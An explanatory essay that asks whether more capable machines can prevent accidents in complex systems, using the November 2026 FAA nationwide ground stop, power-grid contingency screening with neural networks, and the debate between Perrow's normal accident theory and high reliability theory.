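# Can intelligent machines prevent the failures of the complex systems they help to run?

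## What makes complex systems fail, and what machines do in running them

Power grids, air traffic control and cloud computing are complex systems, which means their parts interact in more ways than their designers or operators can list in advance. Automation already does much of the work of running them. The term includes any machine that takes over sensing, deciding or acting from a person, whether it follows fixed rules or has learned from data. Examples are a relay that disconnects an overloaded power line and a program that forecasts air traffic congestion. As these machines grow more capable, the people who build and regulate complex systems have to decide how much responsibility for safety to give them. In November 2026, a failure in American air traffic control that began with a routine job at one remote site stopped departures across the country. That same week, the government received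 an AI tool for planning air traffic nationwide.

### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, sends radar data and radio calls between its sites over a telecommunications network that a contractor, L3Harris Technologies, owns and operates. Parts of that network still use copper telephone lines. The telephone company was withdrawing the copper line to an FAA radio site at El Dorado, Arkansas, according to CBS News' *Ground stop proves "we have to get off old network"*, so L3Harris had to move the site to fibre-optic cable and install a new Juniper Networks device to translate between old and new equipment.

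FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* quotes Bryan Bedford, the FAA's administrator, describing the job to a House subcommittee on 1 December. A technician tried to install the device on 21 October and could not. When he tried again on 13 November, the primary fibre line had a fault that he did not know about, and the device could not configure itself properly. He "ultimately forced it through", Bedford said. That set off a cascade on a backup copper line, and a flood of signalling messages spread from there across the network.

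The flood ran at about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, MeriTalk reports. A modern network could easily handle 250 messages a second, but the FAA's older Cisco routers became unstable. Replacement equipment that L3Harris had installed at a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, about three weeks earlier also began flooding the network when the technician switched on the device in El Dorado, IBTimes UK's *FAA Investigates Routers in Two States After Nationwide Flight Halt* recounts. Controllers at Indianapolis were the first to notice, when they had difficulty talking to flight crews. Soon radar and radio were cutting in and out at 17 of the 22 en route centres, the facilities that direct aircraft at high altitude between airports.

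Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the instability began at 3:36 p.m. Eastern time. Sources disagree about when the FAA stopped departures. IBTimes UK gives 3:54, but Daleo's *FAA Orders National Ground Stop* reports that a controller in Minneapolis announced the stop to pilots at 3:44. Either way, the agency decided in under twenty minutes. The order held departing aircraft on the ground and let the 3,500 or so already in the air continue to their destinations. Controllers guided them all down safely using the frequencies and radar feeds that still worked. L3Harris steadied the network by blocking all traffic from El Dorado and Amarillo, and the FAA disabled the broadcasting function on about 60 similar devices as a precaution. Departures resumed at 8:15 p.m. Airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights over three days, though not every cancellation was due to the stop.

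Bedford blamed an improper configuration and a bad installation. The evening before he testified, L3Harris had instead blamed an "incompatibility" between two types of router, made worse by the move from copper to fibre, and said that it had asked a manufacturer for a software change. The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop* describes a postmortem in which Cisco, one of the manufacturers, said that the two makes can work together and that L3Harris had put devices with a certain broadcasting feature enabled at the edge of the network when they belonged at its centre. AVweb's *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage* reports that the chief executive of Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the other manufacturer, Juniper, said that the device had worked as L3Harris configured it and did not need the feature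 for its job.

Everyone agrees that the new equipment flooded the old. They disagree over whose decision made that possible, and each party has a reason to prefer its own version, since 1.5 million passengers were disrupted and lawsuits are expected. The flood, its two sources and the remedy are reasonably well established, but nobody has yet explained why Amarillo became active when it did. The claims about the faulty fibre line and the forced installation come from a preliminary analysis that the FAA was still evaluating when Bedford testified. The agency had not managed to interview the technician. Duffy told senators on 2 December that L3Harris would not hand over its logs (The Straits Times, *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue*), but L3Harris says it has given full access.

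### Component failure, interaction, coupling and hazard

The simplest kind of failure is component failure, in which a part stops working. In September 2026 a construction crew for the railway company Amtrak cut through a fibre line in New Jersey, and the FAA paused flights across the Northeast. The FAA attributed an earlier outage around Dallas to several failures of telecommunications equipment and to backups that L3Harris had not kept in working order (FOX 4, *DFW Airport, Love Field disruption caused by 'multiple failures' of telecommunications equipment*). Engineers know how to guard against component failures by buying better parts, installing spares and testing the spares, though they do not always do so.

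If Bedford is right, El Dorado had a component failure too, in the fibre line. But a broken line at one radio site should have taken out only that site. The rest of the failure came from the interaction of parts that each behaved as someone had built or configured them, but together produced a result nobody intended. "They did not fail," a Hewlett Packard Enterprise spokesperson said of the devices, and that may be true. Because the problem lay in the interaction, testing the device by itself would have revealed little. Officials say L3Harris had installed the same model at least 68 times without problems, according to Scripps News' *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*.

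Tight coupling turned a local problem into a national one. A system is tightly coupled when a disturbance in one part reaches others quickly, with little slack or time to intervene. Nothing between a radio site in southern Arkansas and the en route centres slowed the messages enough to protect the older routers. Bedford called this "a dormant vulnerability" in the network's design. Controllers also reported trouble on both their primary and backup lines, which makes it a common-cause failure, where several supposedly independent safeguards fail for one shared reason. The ground stop worked partly because it restored some slack. With no new departures, the number of aircraft in the air fell from about 3,500 to fewer than 400 by the time Duffy briefed reporters that evening. Controllers therefore had less and less traffic to separate while engineers looked for the source.

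The flood created a hazard, a state of the system that can lead to a loss if conditions are unfavourable. Novak and McKay report in *Nationwide FAA Ground Stop Is Over, Sean Duffy Says* that Duffy told reporters that evening that it is a risk if controllers cannot reach aircraft or see their positions straight away. An accident is an event in which the loss happens. In aviation the relevant losses are deaths, injuries and wrecked aircraft, so on 13 November there was a hazard for several hours but no accident. The operator of a power grid or a cloud service would count such an outage as an accident, because the hours without service are themselves a loss to its customers. If two aircraft had collided that afternoon, the collision might have been what the sociologist Charles Perrow called a normal accident, one caused by the unforeseen interaction of several small failures.

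### Four roles and three kinds of machine

Machines in such systems differ in what their operators let them do. An adviser recommends an action and a person decides. A monitor measures the system and raises an alarm. An actor with human approval prepares an action and carries it out once a person consents, while an actor alone goes ahead without asking. These permissions are a poor guide to how clever a machine is. For example, a protective relay on a power line acts alone, thousands of times faster than any person could, but follows a single rule about current.

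The relay is a fixed-rule machine, which means engineers specify beforehand what it will do in each condition. So is the collision avoidance system aboard airliners, which detects the transponders of nearby aircraft and advises the pilots to climb or descend. It does not depend on the FAA's network and kept working throughout the ground stop, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two HPE Juniper network routers grounded all US flights on Friday*. The FAA found that one monitor, a system for alerting engineers to overloaded routers, had failed in November 2009, when a router upgrade by L3Harris's predecessor company disrupted American air traffic. The devices at El Dorado and Amarillo were also automated, in a simple way: they tried to connect without anyone approving each attempt. In that sense the ground stop was already a failure of automation, although officials found no sign that artificial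 intelligence had triggered it.

A learned model gets its behaviour from patterns in data. One example is the FAA's new planning tool, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), which uses predictive machine learning rather than generative AI, according to Davis (2026) in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*. SMART acts as an adviser, combining about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, to forecast where congestion will build up. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* that FAA specialists in Washington analyse the output and send suggestions to the national command centre in Virginia. The centre passes them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to follow them. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

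The FAA switched SMART on around Washington's three main airports on 21 September and said that it had helped to reroute 180 flights, saving ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. In October, more than two dozen members of Congress asked the agency to suspend the rollout until it answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight. They also asked for more information about a planned 90-day evaluation period. On 10 November, 50 days after switching the tool on and three days before the ground stop, the FAA announced that it was extending it to all 22 en route centres. The announcement did not address the members' questions about testing and training. According to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, the controllers' union said it had no part in designing or testing the tool.

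The timing invited suspicion, but the same day Air Space Intelligence, which makes SMART, denied any connection with the ground stop. Nothing that has come out since contradicts the denial. SMART plans the flow of air traffic, and the failure was in the underlying telecommunications network. The FAA does not list router traffic among SMART's data, and the tool is meant to cut delays and cancellations rather than improve safety, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*. Even a far more capable version would not have stopped the flood of router traffic.

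An AI agent, the third kind, is a system built on a language model that plans and takes actions through software tools. In a cloud service, an agent can read the logs of a failing application, trace the failure to a recent update and prepare the command that reverses it. If it then waits for an engineer's approval, it is an actor with human approval. If it runs the command itself, it is an actor alone. The software may be identical in both cases, and the only difference may be a setting that someone can change.

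### Where a machine could have prevented the ground stop

The first of several chances to prevent the failure came before anyone drove to El Dorado. Cisco and Hewlett Packard Enterprise both point to a broadcasting feature that was on when it should have been off. A fixed-rule program could have compared every device's settings with a map of the network and flagged the mismatch, if it had the configuration files, an accurate map, and an engineer who had thought to write that rule. L3Harris reports similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disruption, and a model trained on that history would probably have rated the job as safe, as the FAA did. Duffy explained that the agency did such work overnight at large facilities but allowed it by day at remote sites because the risk had historically been very low. It is a plausible guess that an AI agent with the manuals for both makes of router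 and a simulated copy of the network could have found the conflict without any precedent.

The failed attempt of 21 October was another chance to stop the sequence of events Bedford describes. A machine that tested the fibre line and held the work order until the line passed would have stopped it. The machine would need hardly any intelligence, only a measurement of the line and the authority to delay a job.

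It is harder to justify giving a machine this authority over the work done on 13 November. To stop the technician from forcing the configuration through, the machine would have had to overrule an experienced man who could see the equipment and had done the same work many times. Presumably technicians who force a configuration through are usually right. A lock that always blocked them would leave sites disconnected, and a lock with an override would have depended on the judgement of the technician, who lacked the crucial fact on this occasion.

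Once the flood began, a monitor would have been the useful machine. Officials eventually identified El Dorado and Amarillo by the rate of connections coming from each, and software can count connections in seconds. An FAA employee helped pinpoint El Dorado hours after the trouble started, and Cisco's postmortem attributed part of the delay to L3Harris, which was slow to detect the instability. A faster search would have shortened the ground stop, but preventing it would have required finding both sites and cutting them off within the few minutes before the FAA acted. A person could have approved that if the alarm was clear and someone was watching. Otherwise the machine would have needed permission to act alone. El Dorado carries radio calls and Amarillo carries radar, so blocking either site on a false alarm would take a working radio or radar feed away from controllers with aircraft in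 the air.

The data were also a problem. The Straits Times paraphrases Duffy as telling the Senate that L3Harris had "wholly insufficient" equipment for monitoring its network and that the FAA would bring in another company to watch it. Even a capable machine cannot use logs that stay on a contractor's servers. WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* reports that Bedford does not think the procedures adopted after the 2009 outage to safeguard system changes have been effective.

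There is a decent case that machines, several of them quite simple, could have prevented this nationwide ground stop. But the case is made in hindsight, with each check aimed at a fault that investigators have since described. It also supports only the weaker of two claims that people tend to confuse. The weaker claim is that complex systems would have fewer accidents with more capable machines than without them. This could be true even if the machines caused some accidents, provided they prevented more, and counting accidents could in principle settle it. The stronger claim is that safety can be left to the machine, with no person ready to take over and no separate equipment to block its mistakes. For that to be true, the machine would have to handle interactions that nobody anticipated, because no one can list every interaction in a complex system in advance.

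## The argument that more capable machines would prevent accidents

People who expect capable machines to prevent accidents usually start from the limits of human operators. *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025), an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers, describes control rooms where people watch thousands of data points and make split-second decisions, with help from automation that follows pre-programmed rules. In the spring of 2025, a blackout swept across Spain and Portugal over ten hours and caused at least eight deaths, and a fire at an electrical substation closed Heathrow Airport for a day. Dalrymple thinks AI could help with both kinds of incident, but the Spanish authorities were still investigating when he wrote, so his view of the blackout was an informed guess.

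### Early signs, speed and attention

A simple alarm compares one measurement with one limit. A transformer that has ageing oil and worn insulation and often runs hot might stay within every limit and still be close to failure. Dalrymple suggests a specialised AI system that would watch for all three conditions, which experts believed may have contributed to the Heathrow fire. *AI for the Grid*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes the same claim more generally. It says that AI can detect subtle shifts in large, noisy datasets, and that better weather models can show utilities where to trim trees and station repair crews before a storm.

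The FAA is buying something similar for aviation. Jalopnik's *FAA Announces AI Models To Fix Its Safety And Congestion Issues* describes Foundry, a product of the defence contractor Palantir, which will search data scattered across the government for places and practices that cause more trouble than normal. People will review the results, and the FAA can turn them into guidance or upgrades. The search can find raised risk, but it can't predict particular accidents, such as Jalopnik's example of the March collision between an Air Canada Express flight and a fire truck.

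Speed matters most in a cascade. When a power line disconnects, its load shifts at once to other lines. If one of them overloads, its relay disconnects it too, and the load moves to the lines that remain. Relays act fast enough to keep up, but a simple relay measures only its own line. A more capable machine could choose just as quickly between actions such as discharging batteries in one district or cutting off some customers in another, so that the next line never overloads. Dalrymple expects AI to respond to trouble on the grid within milliseconds. Researchers at the US Department of Energy's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) expect that machine learning in local equipment would make instant local decisions feasible, according to the laboratory's *An Electric Grid That Thinks Ahead* (2024). Neither describes a learned controller that has stopped a cascade on a working grid.

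Machines also do not get tired, so they check every feed as carefully at four in the morning as at noon. This is part of the appeal of putting AI agents on call for cloud outages, but it is mostly an argument for automation of any kind, because a fixed-rule alarm does not tire either. Greater capability helps when hundreds of alarms sound together and someone has to work out which one came from the original fault.

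### Ashby's law of requisite variety

There is also a theoretical argument for machines with a wide range of responses. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), set out his law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). The law holds that a controller needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances to counter.

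Suppose a grid faces 200 kinds of disturbance, its operators have 20 responses, and any given response leads to a different result for each disturbance. Even if the operators always choose the best response, the disturbances will lead to at least ten different results (200 ÷ 20). To get the one result they want, a steady supply, they would need 200 responses.

The argument favours capable machines because a fixed-rule machine has only the responses engineers wrote for it, and people improvise slowly. Thirty switches with two positions each can be set in more than a billion ways. No rulebook covers them all, and no operator could compare them during a cascading failure. A machine that can predict the effects of untried settings can use many more of them.

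Having enough responses is necessary but not sufficient. A machine with a billion options can still choose a bad one, and it can't reliably choose a good one unless its sensors can tell the disturbances apart. Operators can also satisfy the law without a cleverer controller, by finding a single response that works for many disturbances. The ground stop of 13 November was one such response. Stopping departures would have reduced the danger from almost any fault in the network, and the FAA could do it before anyone knew which fault it had. Grid operators get a similar benefit from spinning reserves, power plants that run at part load so they can quickly make up a shortfall, whatever caused it.

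### Searching for dangerous combinations

Operators can also look for dangerous failures before they happen. Grid operators do this under the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to keep working after the loss of any one major component, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. N is the number of components, so N-2 means the loss of two and N-k the loss of k. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) requires operators to meet the N-1 rule (Kaplunovich, 2013, *Fast selection of N-2 contingencies for online security assessment*).

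To check that a grid meets the rule, software removes one component at a time from a model of the grid and calculates where the power would go. Operators run a predefined list of such cases every 5 to 30 minutes, according to *Towards Practical Physics-Informed ML Design and Evaluation for Power Grid* (2022). The Texas operator runs its list every 5 minutes, and NERC requires a run at least every 30 minutes.

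The equations for each case multiply voltages by one another, so the software typically solves them by the Newton-Raphson method, in which it guesses an answer, measures the error, corrects the guess and repeats. A linear approximation called DC power flow is faster, but it leaves out energy losses and differences in voltage level.

A grid with 10,000 elements has 10,000 possible single failures, about 50 million possible pairs of failures (10,000 × 9,999 ÷ 2) and about 170 billion possible triples (10,000 × 9,999 × 9,998 ÷ 6). The table shows how long one processor would take to check them all if each case took a millisecond (a round figure for illustration), and if each case ran a thousand times faster.

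| Elements lost at once | Number of cases | Time at one millisecond each | Time at one microsecond each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| 2 | about 50 million | 14 hours | 50 seconds |
| 3 | about 170 billion | 5.3 years | 46 hours |

With a thousandfold gain in speed, pairs would therefore fit within a five-minute cycle, but triples would still take far longer. A thousand processors working in parallel would achieve about the same.

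Operators also cannot do the long calculation once and reuse the answers. Mai, Xiao and Weng (2026) point out in *Scalable and Reliable State-Aware Inference of High-Impact N-k Contingencies* that a combination of outages that is harmless under light load may become critical when the grid is under stress. N-1 therefore remains the main operating standard. Beyond it, operators use rules of thumb to pick the combinations that deserve a full calculation, and nobody has established that these rules catch all the critical ones.

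Learned models could widen the search by making each case faster to compute. Researchers solve many cases with the slow physical calculations, then train a neural network on the results to predict the grid's voltages directly from the power entering and leaving each point. Many use a graph neural network, whose structure follows the grid's layout. A survey, *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), calls fast substitutes for slow physical calculations the clearest use of these networks in running a grid.

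*Physics-informed GNN for medium-high voltage AC power flow with edge-aware attention* (2025) compares the speed of a graph neural network with that of an optimised Newton-Raphson solver. The test used 4,096 cases at each grid size, from 4 to 1,024 buses, which are the junctions where lines, generators and customers connect. On average, the neural network on one graphics processor processed about three times as many cases in the same time as the solver running 20 parallel processes. A basic version of the model, without the correction step used in the timed version, had a typical error on high-voltage grids of 0.8% of normal voltage and two-thirds of a degree in voltage angle.

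*A Hybrid GNN-LSE Method for Fast, Robust, and Physically-Consistent AC Power Flow* (2025) reports far larger speed-ups, of roughly 7,000 to 8,400 times, on a 118-bus test grid. Much of the difference probably comes from the solver each team chose as its baseline. On the illustrative grid, a threefold gain would cut the time for all pairs from 14 hours to just under five. A gain of 8,400 times would cut it to six seconds, though the triples would still take more than five hours.

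Average error is also a poor measure of accuracy in the cases that matter most, because only a small share of combinations is dangerous. Mai and colleagues note that approximations may lose accuracy under the stressed conditions in which those combinations arise. A learned screening tool can misclassify a critical combination as safe and so cause an outage, according to *Fast and Reliable N-k Contingency Screening with Input-Convex Neural Networks* (2024).

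Training is another obstacle. A model trained on the intact grid doesn't automatically work when a line is missing, and training a separate model for every missing line would be impractical. *Expediting AC Contingency Analysis using a Basecase Machine Learning Model* (Rahman and Kekatos, 2026) avoids this by treating the loss of a line as a change in the power entering or leaving the intact grid at the two ends of that line, which is mathematically equivalent. The method gives the intact-grid model an adjusted input, uses the model's output to correct the adjustment, and repeats until the output settles. On a synthetic Texas grid with 6,717 buses, it settled for every single-line loss that would not split the grid, with errors close to those for the intact grid. It was substantially faster than Newton-Raphson and more accurate than the DC approximation. It covers only single failures, though,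 so it helps the search for combinations mainly by freeing computing time.

Mai and colleagues use a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators, to propose combinations of failures that are likely to be severe in the grid's current state. Conventional software then checks this shortlist instead of every combination. On test grids of up to 118 buses, this found more severe combinations than random selection did with the same number of checks, but random selection is easy to beat. The network that picked out the training examples was trained only on the intact grid and single failures, so it would probably be weakest on combinations that are dangerous even though each failure is harmless by itself.

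In some cases a better conventional algorithm may be enough. Kaplunovich's method uses no machine learning, yet on a model of the Polish grid with about 3,000 buses it certified 99.9% of pairs as safe. If the same held for the 10,000-element grid, about 50,000 pairs would remain, and checking them at a millisecond each would take less than a minute. However, the method relies on the DC approximation, so a pair it certifies as safe could still cause a voltage collapse.

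All these methods search through combinations of components that someone has already listed. A search could have found the combination behind the ground stop only if an engineer had included the new device's settings and the older routers' limits in the model. A more capable machine might suggest additions to the list, but speeding up the power-flow calculations would not produce any.

### Hidden faults and shared lessons

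Some faults do nothing until an unusual event exposes them, like the "dormant vulnerability" that Bedford described in the FAA's network. A machine that can read old code and configuration files might find them before that happens. OpenAI is offering this service to utilities, mainly as a defence against hackers. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support to help the operators of water systems, electric grids and other essential services find weaknesses in their software and develop and test repairs.

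OpenAI says that after recent attacks on American water systems, teams used its support to review code and configurations, develop patches and confirm that the patches worked, while the water systems kept running. It doesn't say how many faults they found or how serious they were. This security work is also narrower than accident prevention. Some flaws that a hacker could exploit could also cause trouble by accident, but two secure devices can still interact badly. The configuration review is closest to what the FAA needed.

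Once someone has found a fault, a machine could check every other site for it. The FAA did something similar after the ground stop, when it changed a setting on devices elsewhere, but it knew what to look for. When a lesson is harder to describe, human workers have to learn it through bulletins and retraining, while an operator with the same learned model at every site could update every copy at once. This works only after something has gone wrong or nearly gone wrong, and a mistaken update would spread just as quickly.

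### The advocates and their interests

Most of the people and organisations making this case have a stake in it. Dalrymple directs the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds the kind of research his essay calls for. PNNL develops several of the grid tools it describes. CSIS reports no direct sponsorship for its paper but thanks NVIDIA, a major maker of AI chips, for the chance to present it at a climate event.

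OpenAI has the most direct commercial interest in this argument. *Sam Altman pitches utilities on AI grid defense* (Mak, Politico, 2026) reports that OpenAI had been meeting power companies since 20 July. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to executives from companies including Duke Energy, Exelon and Southern Co. about OpenAI's efforts to stop people misusing advanced models against the grid, and about using its Daybreak products to strengthen their defences. The talks took place while further details were emerging about the role of OpenAI's own products in a large cyberattack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* notes that the $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products, which the company wants recipients to use within six months. The offer may be useful, since many of these organisations lack the money and staff to defend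 themselves, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026).

OpenAI is also becoming a very large electricity customer. NetNewsLedger's *OpenAI offers to reduce data-centre demand when power grids are strained* (2026) reports that OpenAI's planned campus in Georgia is expected to need about 3,200 megawatts, and that Georgia Power could cut up to 1,000 of those when demand is high. Geman's *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts* (2026) reports that the company has promised similar flexibility at the other American campuses it develops directly, for use when extreme weather or another emergency strains the grid. These cuts would give the grid more spare capacity, and they require a contract and a control system more than an intelligent machine. But the campus also adds load to the grid, and Mai and colleagues name large data centres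 among the developments that can reduce a grid's operating margins.

These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but they are a reason to ask for evidence, and there is little of it from daily operation. CSIS cites an International Energy Agency survey in which 70% of grid operators used AI for planning and looking after equipment, but only 23% used it in daily operations such as forecasting demand. Operators were sceptical about relying on it for critical decisions and preferred to use it as an adviser. When PNNL trained an algorithm on data from the grid that serves the eastern half of the United States, the algorithm's confidence score was 85%. Experts who reviewed the data could predict some of the algorithm's behaviour that the score could not.

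### From fewer accidents to leaving safety to the machine

None of these advocates argues that safety can be left to the machine. CSIS warns that AI could cause new kinds of failure in the grid, and recommends human oversight of critical decisions and redundant systems in case the AI fails. PNNL wants experts to stay involved in decisions. OpenAI recommends a security process in which AI agents prepare repairs for review. Dalrymple writes that "probably safe" is not good enough for a power grid.

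Most of the mechanisms support only the weaker claim, that complex systems would have fewer accidents with more capable machines. Spotting early signs, staying alert, searching combinations, finding hidden faults and sharing lessons all help operators catch more dangers, but don't guarantee that they catch every one. A search that finds a thousand dangerous pairs and misses ten makes the grid safer, but any of those ten could still cause a grid with no other protection to fail.

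Even the weaker claim depends on what operators do with the improvement. CSIS also recommends using AI to estimate how much power a line can carry in the current weather, so that operators can raise its limit on a cool or windy day. Dalrymple objects to the cost and waste of keeping extra fossil-fuel plants ready. Raising line limits and keeping fewer plants ready are both reasonable ways to save money, but they leave less spare capacity for an emergency. Only accident rates can show whether the machines have prevented more trouble than the loss of spare capacity has caused.

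Speed is the best argument for the stronger claim. If a cascade leaves two seconds to act, a person on standby can't do much. Ashby's law suggests that a simple blocking device may not be much better, because a device with only a few responses will sometimes let a harmful action through or block a useful one. A defender of the stronger claim could therefore argue that a backup slower or cruder than the machine adds little safety. But the weakness of the backups doesn't show that the machine will choose correctly. To show that, its builders would need either good evidence that it chooses well in situations nobody anticipated or a proof that none of its possible actions could cause serious harm.

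Dalrymple wants proof that an AI system will keep a power grid within safe limits before anyone puts it to work. Engineers would build a mathematical model of the grid and write requirements, such as a minimum voltage, as equations. The AI system would then have to prove that its actions meet those requirements under every operating condition in the model, and a separate program would check the proof. In mid-2025 his teams were still developing the mathematical languages this requires. The proof would hold only while the real grid matched the model, which may well omit interactions that nobody foresaw. Dalrymple therefore wants operators to keep monitoring the grid for mismatches. If they find one, the proof no longer applies, and someone or something other than the AI system has to be ready to keep the grid safe.

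## The argument that automation creates accidents of its own

A machine that prevents accidents in a complex system is also another part of that system, and it can interact with the other parts in ways nobody anticipated. Critics of automation start from this point. The best-known version of their argument is in Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Perrow concluded that some systems will eventually have a serious accident, however hard people try to prevent it. He called such accidents normal because they follow from the nature of the system, though he thought they were rare.

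### Interaction and coupling

Perrow's *Accidents, Normal*, a later encyclopedia entry on the theory, sorts systems along two dimensions, the first of which is how their parts interact. In a linear system, parts affect one another in a sequence that operators can follow, so a jam in the middle of an assembly line does not combine unexpectedly with a fault near the end. In a complex system, parts serve several purposes or feed back into one another, and operators have to infer what is happening from indirect readings. For example, a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another links the two stages.

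The second dimension is coupling. In a tightly coupled system, steps cannot wait or change order, and there are few substitutes for missing supplies, equipment or staff. In a loosely coupled system, people can delay steps and improvise. The two dimensions are independent, so a system can fall into any of four combinations.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams | Nuclear plants |
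| Loose coupling | Most manufacturing | Universities |

When a dam fails, everyone can understand what happened, even if nobody could have stopped it. Surprises are common at universities, but a dean can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. Nuclear plants have both problems, because their complexity hides what is going wrong and their tight coupling leaves no time to work it out. At Three Mile Island, operators could easily have handled any one of the four failures alone, but the combination misled them, and they made the accident worse by following their training.

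Perrow counts air transport among the complex and tightly coupled systems, but he says that narrow routes and rules for keeping aircraft apart have loosened its coupling. A system's position in the table can therefore change, and its layers can have different positions. On 13 November the air traffic had slack, but the router network supporting it had almost none.

Perrow recommends redesigning, sharply scaling back or abandoning systems that are complex, tightly coupled and capable of killing hundreds of people at once. He does not think more safeguards will be enough.

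### Why safeguards can backfire

A system with ten parts has 45 possible pairs of parts (10 × 9 ÷ 2). Adding a safeguard as an eleventh part raises the number of pairs to 55 and the number of possible triples from 120 to 165. Most of these combinations will never matter, but someone has to confirm that. At Three Mile Island, one of the four failures was in a newly installed safety device.

The number of new combinations that matter depends on how much of the system the safeguard interacts with. A valve that opens at a set pressure interacts with very little, while a learned model that reads every sensor and can move every valve is connected to the whole plant. Perrow's objection therefore applies more strongly to more capable safeguards.

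The political scientist Scott Sagan, who extended the theory, argued that backups can also change how people behave. Workers may neglect a check because they assume someone or something else will do it, and managers may run the system faster because they feel protected. Neither Sagan's argument nor Perrow's shows that safeguards cause more accidents than they prevent. That depends on the safeguard, and has to be settled with evidence about each one.

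### Central and local control at once

Perrow also argues that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled needs two conflicting kinds of management. Because it is tightly coupled, events move fast and only the people at the top can see the whole system, so it needs central control. But it also needs local control because it is complex, and only the people closest to the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small faults. The ground stop illustrates both needs. Only a central authority could halt departures across the country within minutes, but a technician in Arkansas was best placed to see that something was wrong with the new device. He could not see what the device was doing to routers elsewhere.

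Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, thought that good organisations could meet both needs. They studied three that ran dangerous technology with very few failures: the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers, the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California and the FAA's air traffic control system. Roberts suggested calling an organisation a high reliability organisation if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not.

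Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) write in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* that such organisations set their goals centrally but decentralise decisions. Everyone trains constantly and learns the same priorities, so a junior operator acting alone will probably do roughly what senior managers would have wanted.

The organisational theorist Karl Weick and two colleagues later described five habits that these organisations share. They study every near miss, and treat a long period without problems as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. They seek several explanations for anything strange. A small group always keeps track of what the system is doing, and teams practise improvising. Anyone can halt operations, and staff circulate reports of a problem widely, hoping to reach someone who understands it.

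In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich (2018) asks what these habits would require of AI. He wants AI systems to watch their own behaviour, the human team and the surroundings for anomalies, and to combine several different models so that one model's error does not decide the outcome. He also wants them to pass problems to the right person and behave predictably. He even proposes letting them watch the team for complacency and stop work if they find it.

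Dietterich would also keep AI out of any setting where the organisation around it cannot be highly reliable. Facial recognition at 15 public events in South Wales correctly identified 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms. Officers could tolerate the false alarms if they had time to check each one, but not if they faced someone who might be armed. The same reasoning would rule out many uses of AI in tightly coupled systems, where nobody has time to check an alarm. Automation would also make it harder for operators to stay able to improvise, because, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued, they lose skills they have little chance to practise.

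Sagan tested the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using accidents and near misses from the American nuclear weapons system. Maas (2018) writes in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* that this system linked early-warning satellites, bombers on airborne alert and command posts so closely that small faults could grow into major false alarms. Perrow reports that Sagan found high reliability theory inadequate. The organisations protected their own interests, so training was ineffective, and they often learned nothing from an accident or drew a harmful lesson.

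Perrow is not a neutral judge of that result. A defender of high reliability theory could reply that none of the false alarms started a nuclear war, and that this is an impressive record by Roberts's standard. Still, Sagan's evidence counts against the assumption that organisations will learn from near misses because the stakes are high.

Machines might help people learn from near misses, because software could log every one, including those that people might hide to protect their careers. But the organisation that owns the software usually owns the logs too, and it may not want to share them, as the dispute over L3Harris's logs suggests.

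### Whether any evidence could refute Perrow

Critics complain that Perrow's theory is hard to refute. Decades of safe operation at a nuclear plant fit the theory, because normal accidents are rare, but so does a meltdown after gross mistakes, because Perrow classes such events as avoidable component failures. He puts Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Challenger space shuttle and the Exxon Valdez oil spill in that category. Yet *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023), an essay that applies his theory to AI, cites Chernobyl as a disaster that unfolded much as he had outlined. The theory needs sharper definitions if its supporters disagree about so famous a case.

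Complexity and coupling are also hard to measure. Williams and Yampolskiy accept that judgements of complexity are subjective, since a process that baffles a new operator may look linear to an experienced one. But Perrow cites Wolf and Berniker (1999), who measured both dimensions in the petroleum industry and found support for the theory.

He also reported contrary evidence. Many computer systems failed when the year changed to 2000, but the failures stayed isolated, and he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought. In the same entry he wrote that the growth of air travel guaranteed catastrophic accidents every month, a prediction specific enough to check against accident records.

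Shrivastava and colleagues, whose work Williams and Yampolskiy summarise, think the two schools were talking past each other because they ignored time. Even if an accident is certain eventually, they argue that its "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes", since the wait can be far longer than anyone will run the system.

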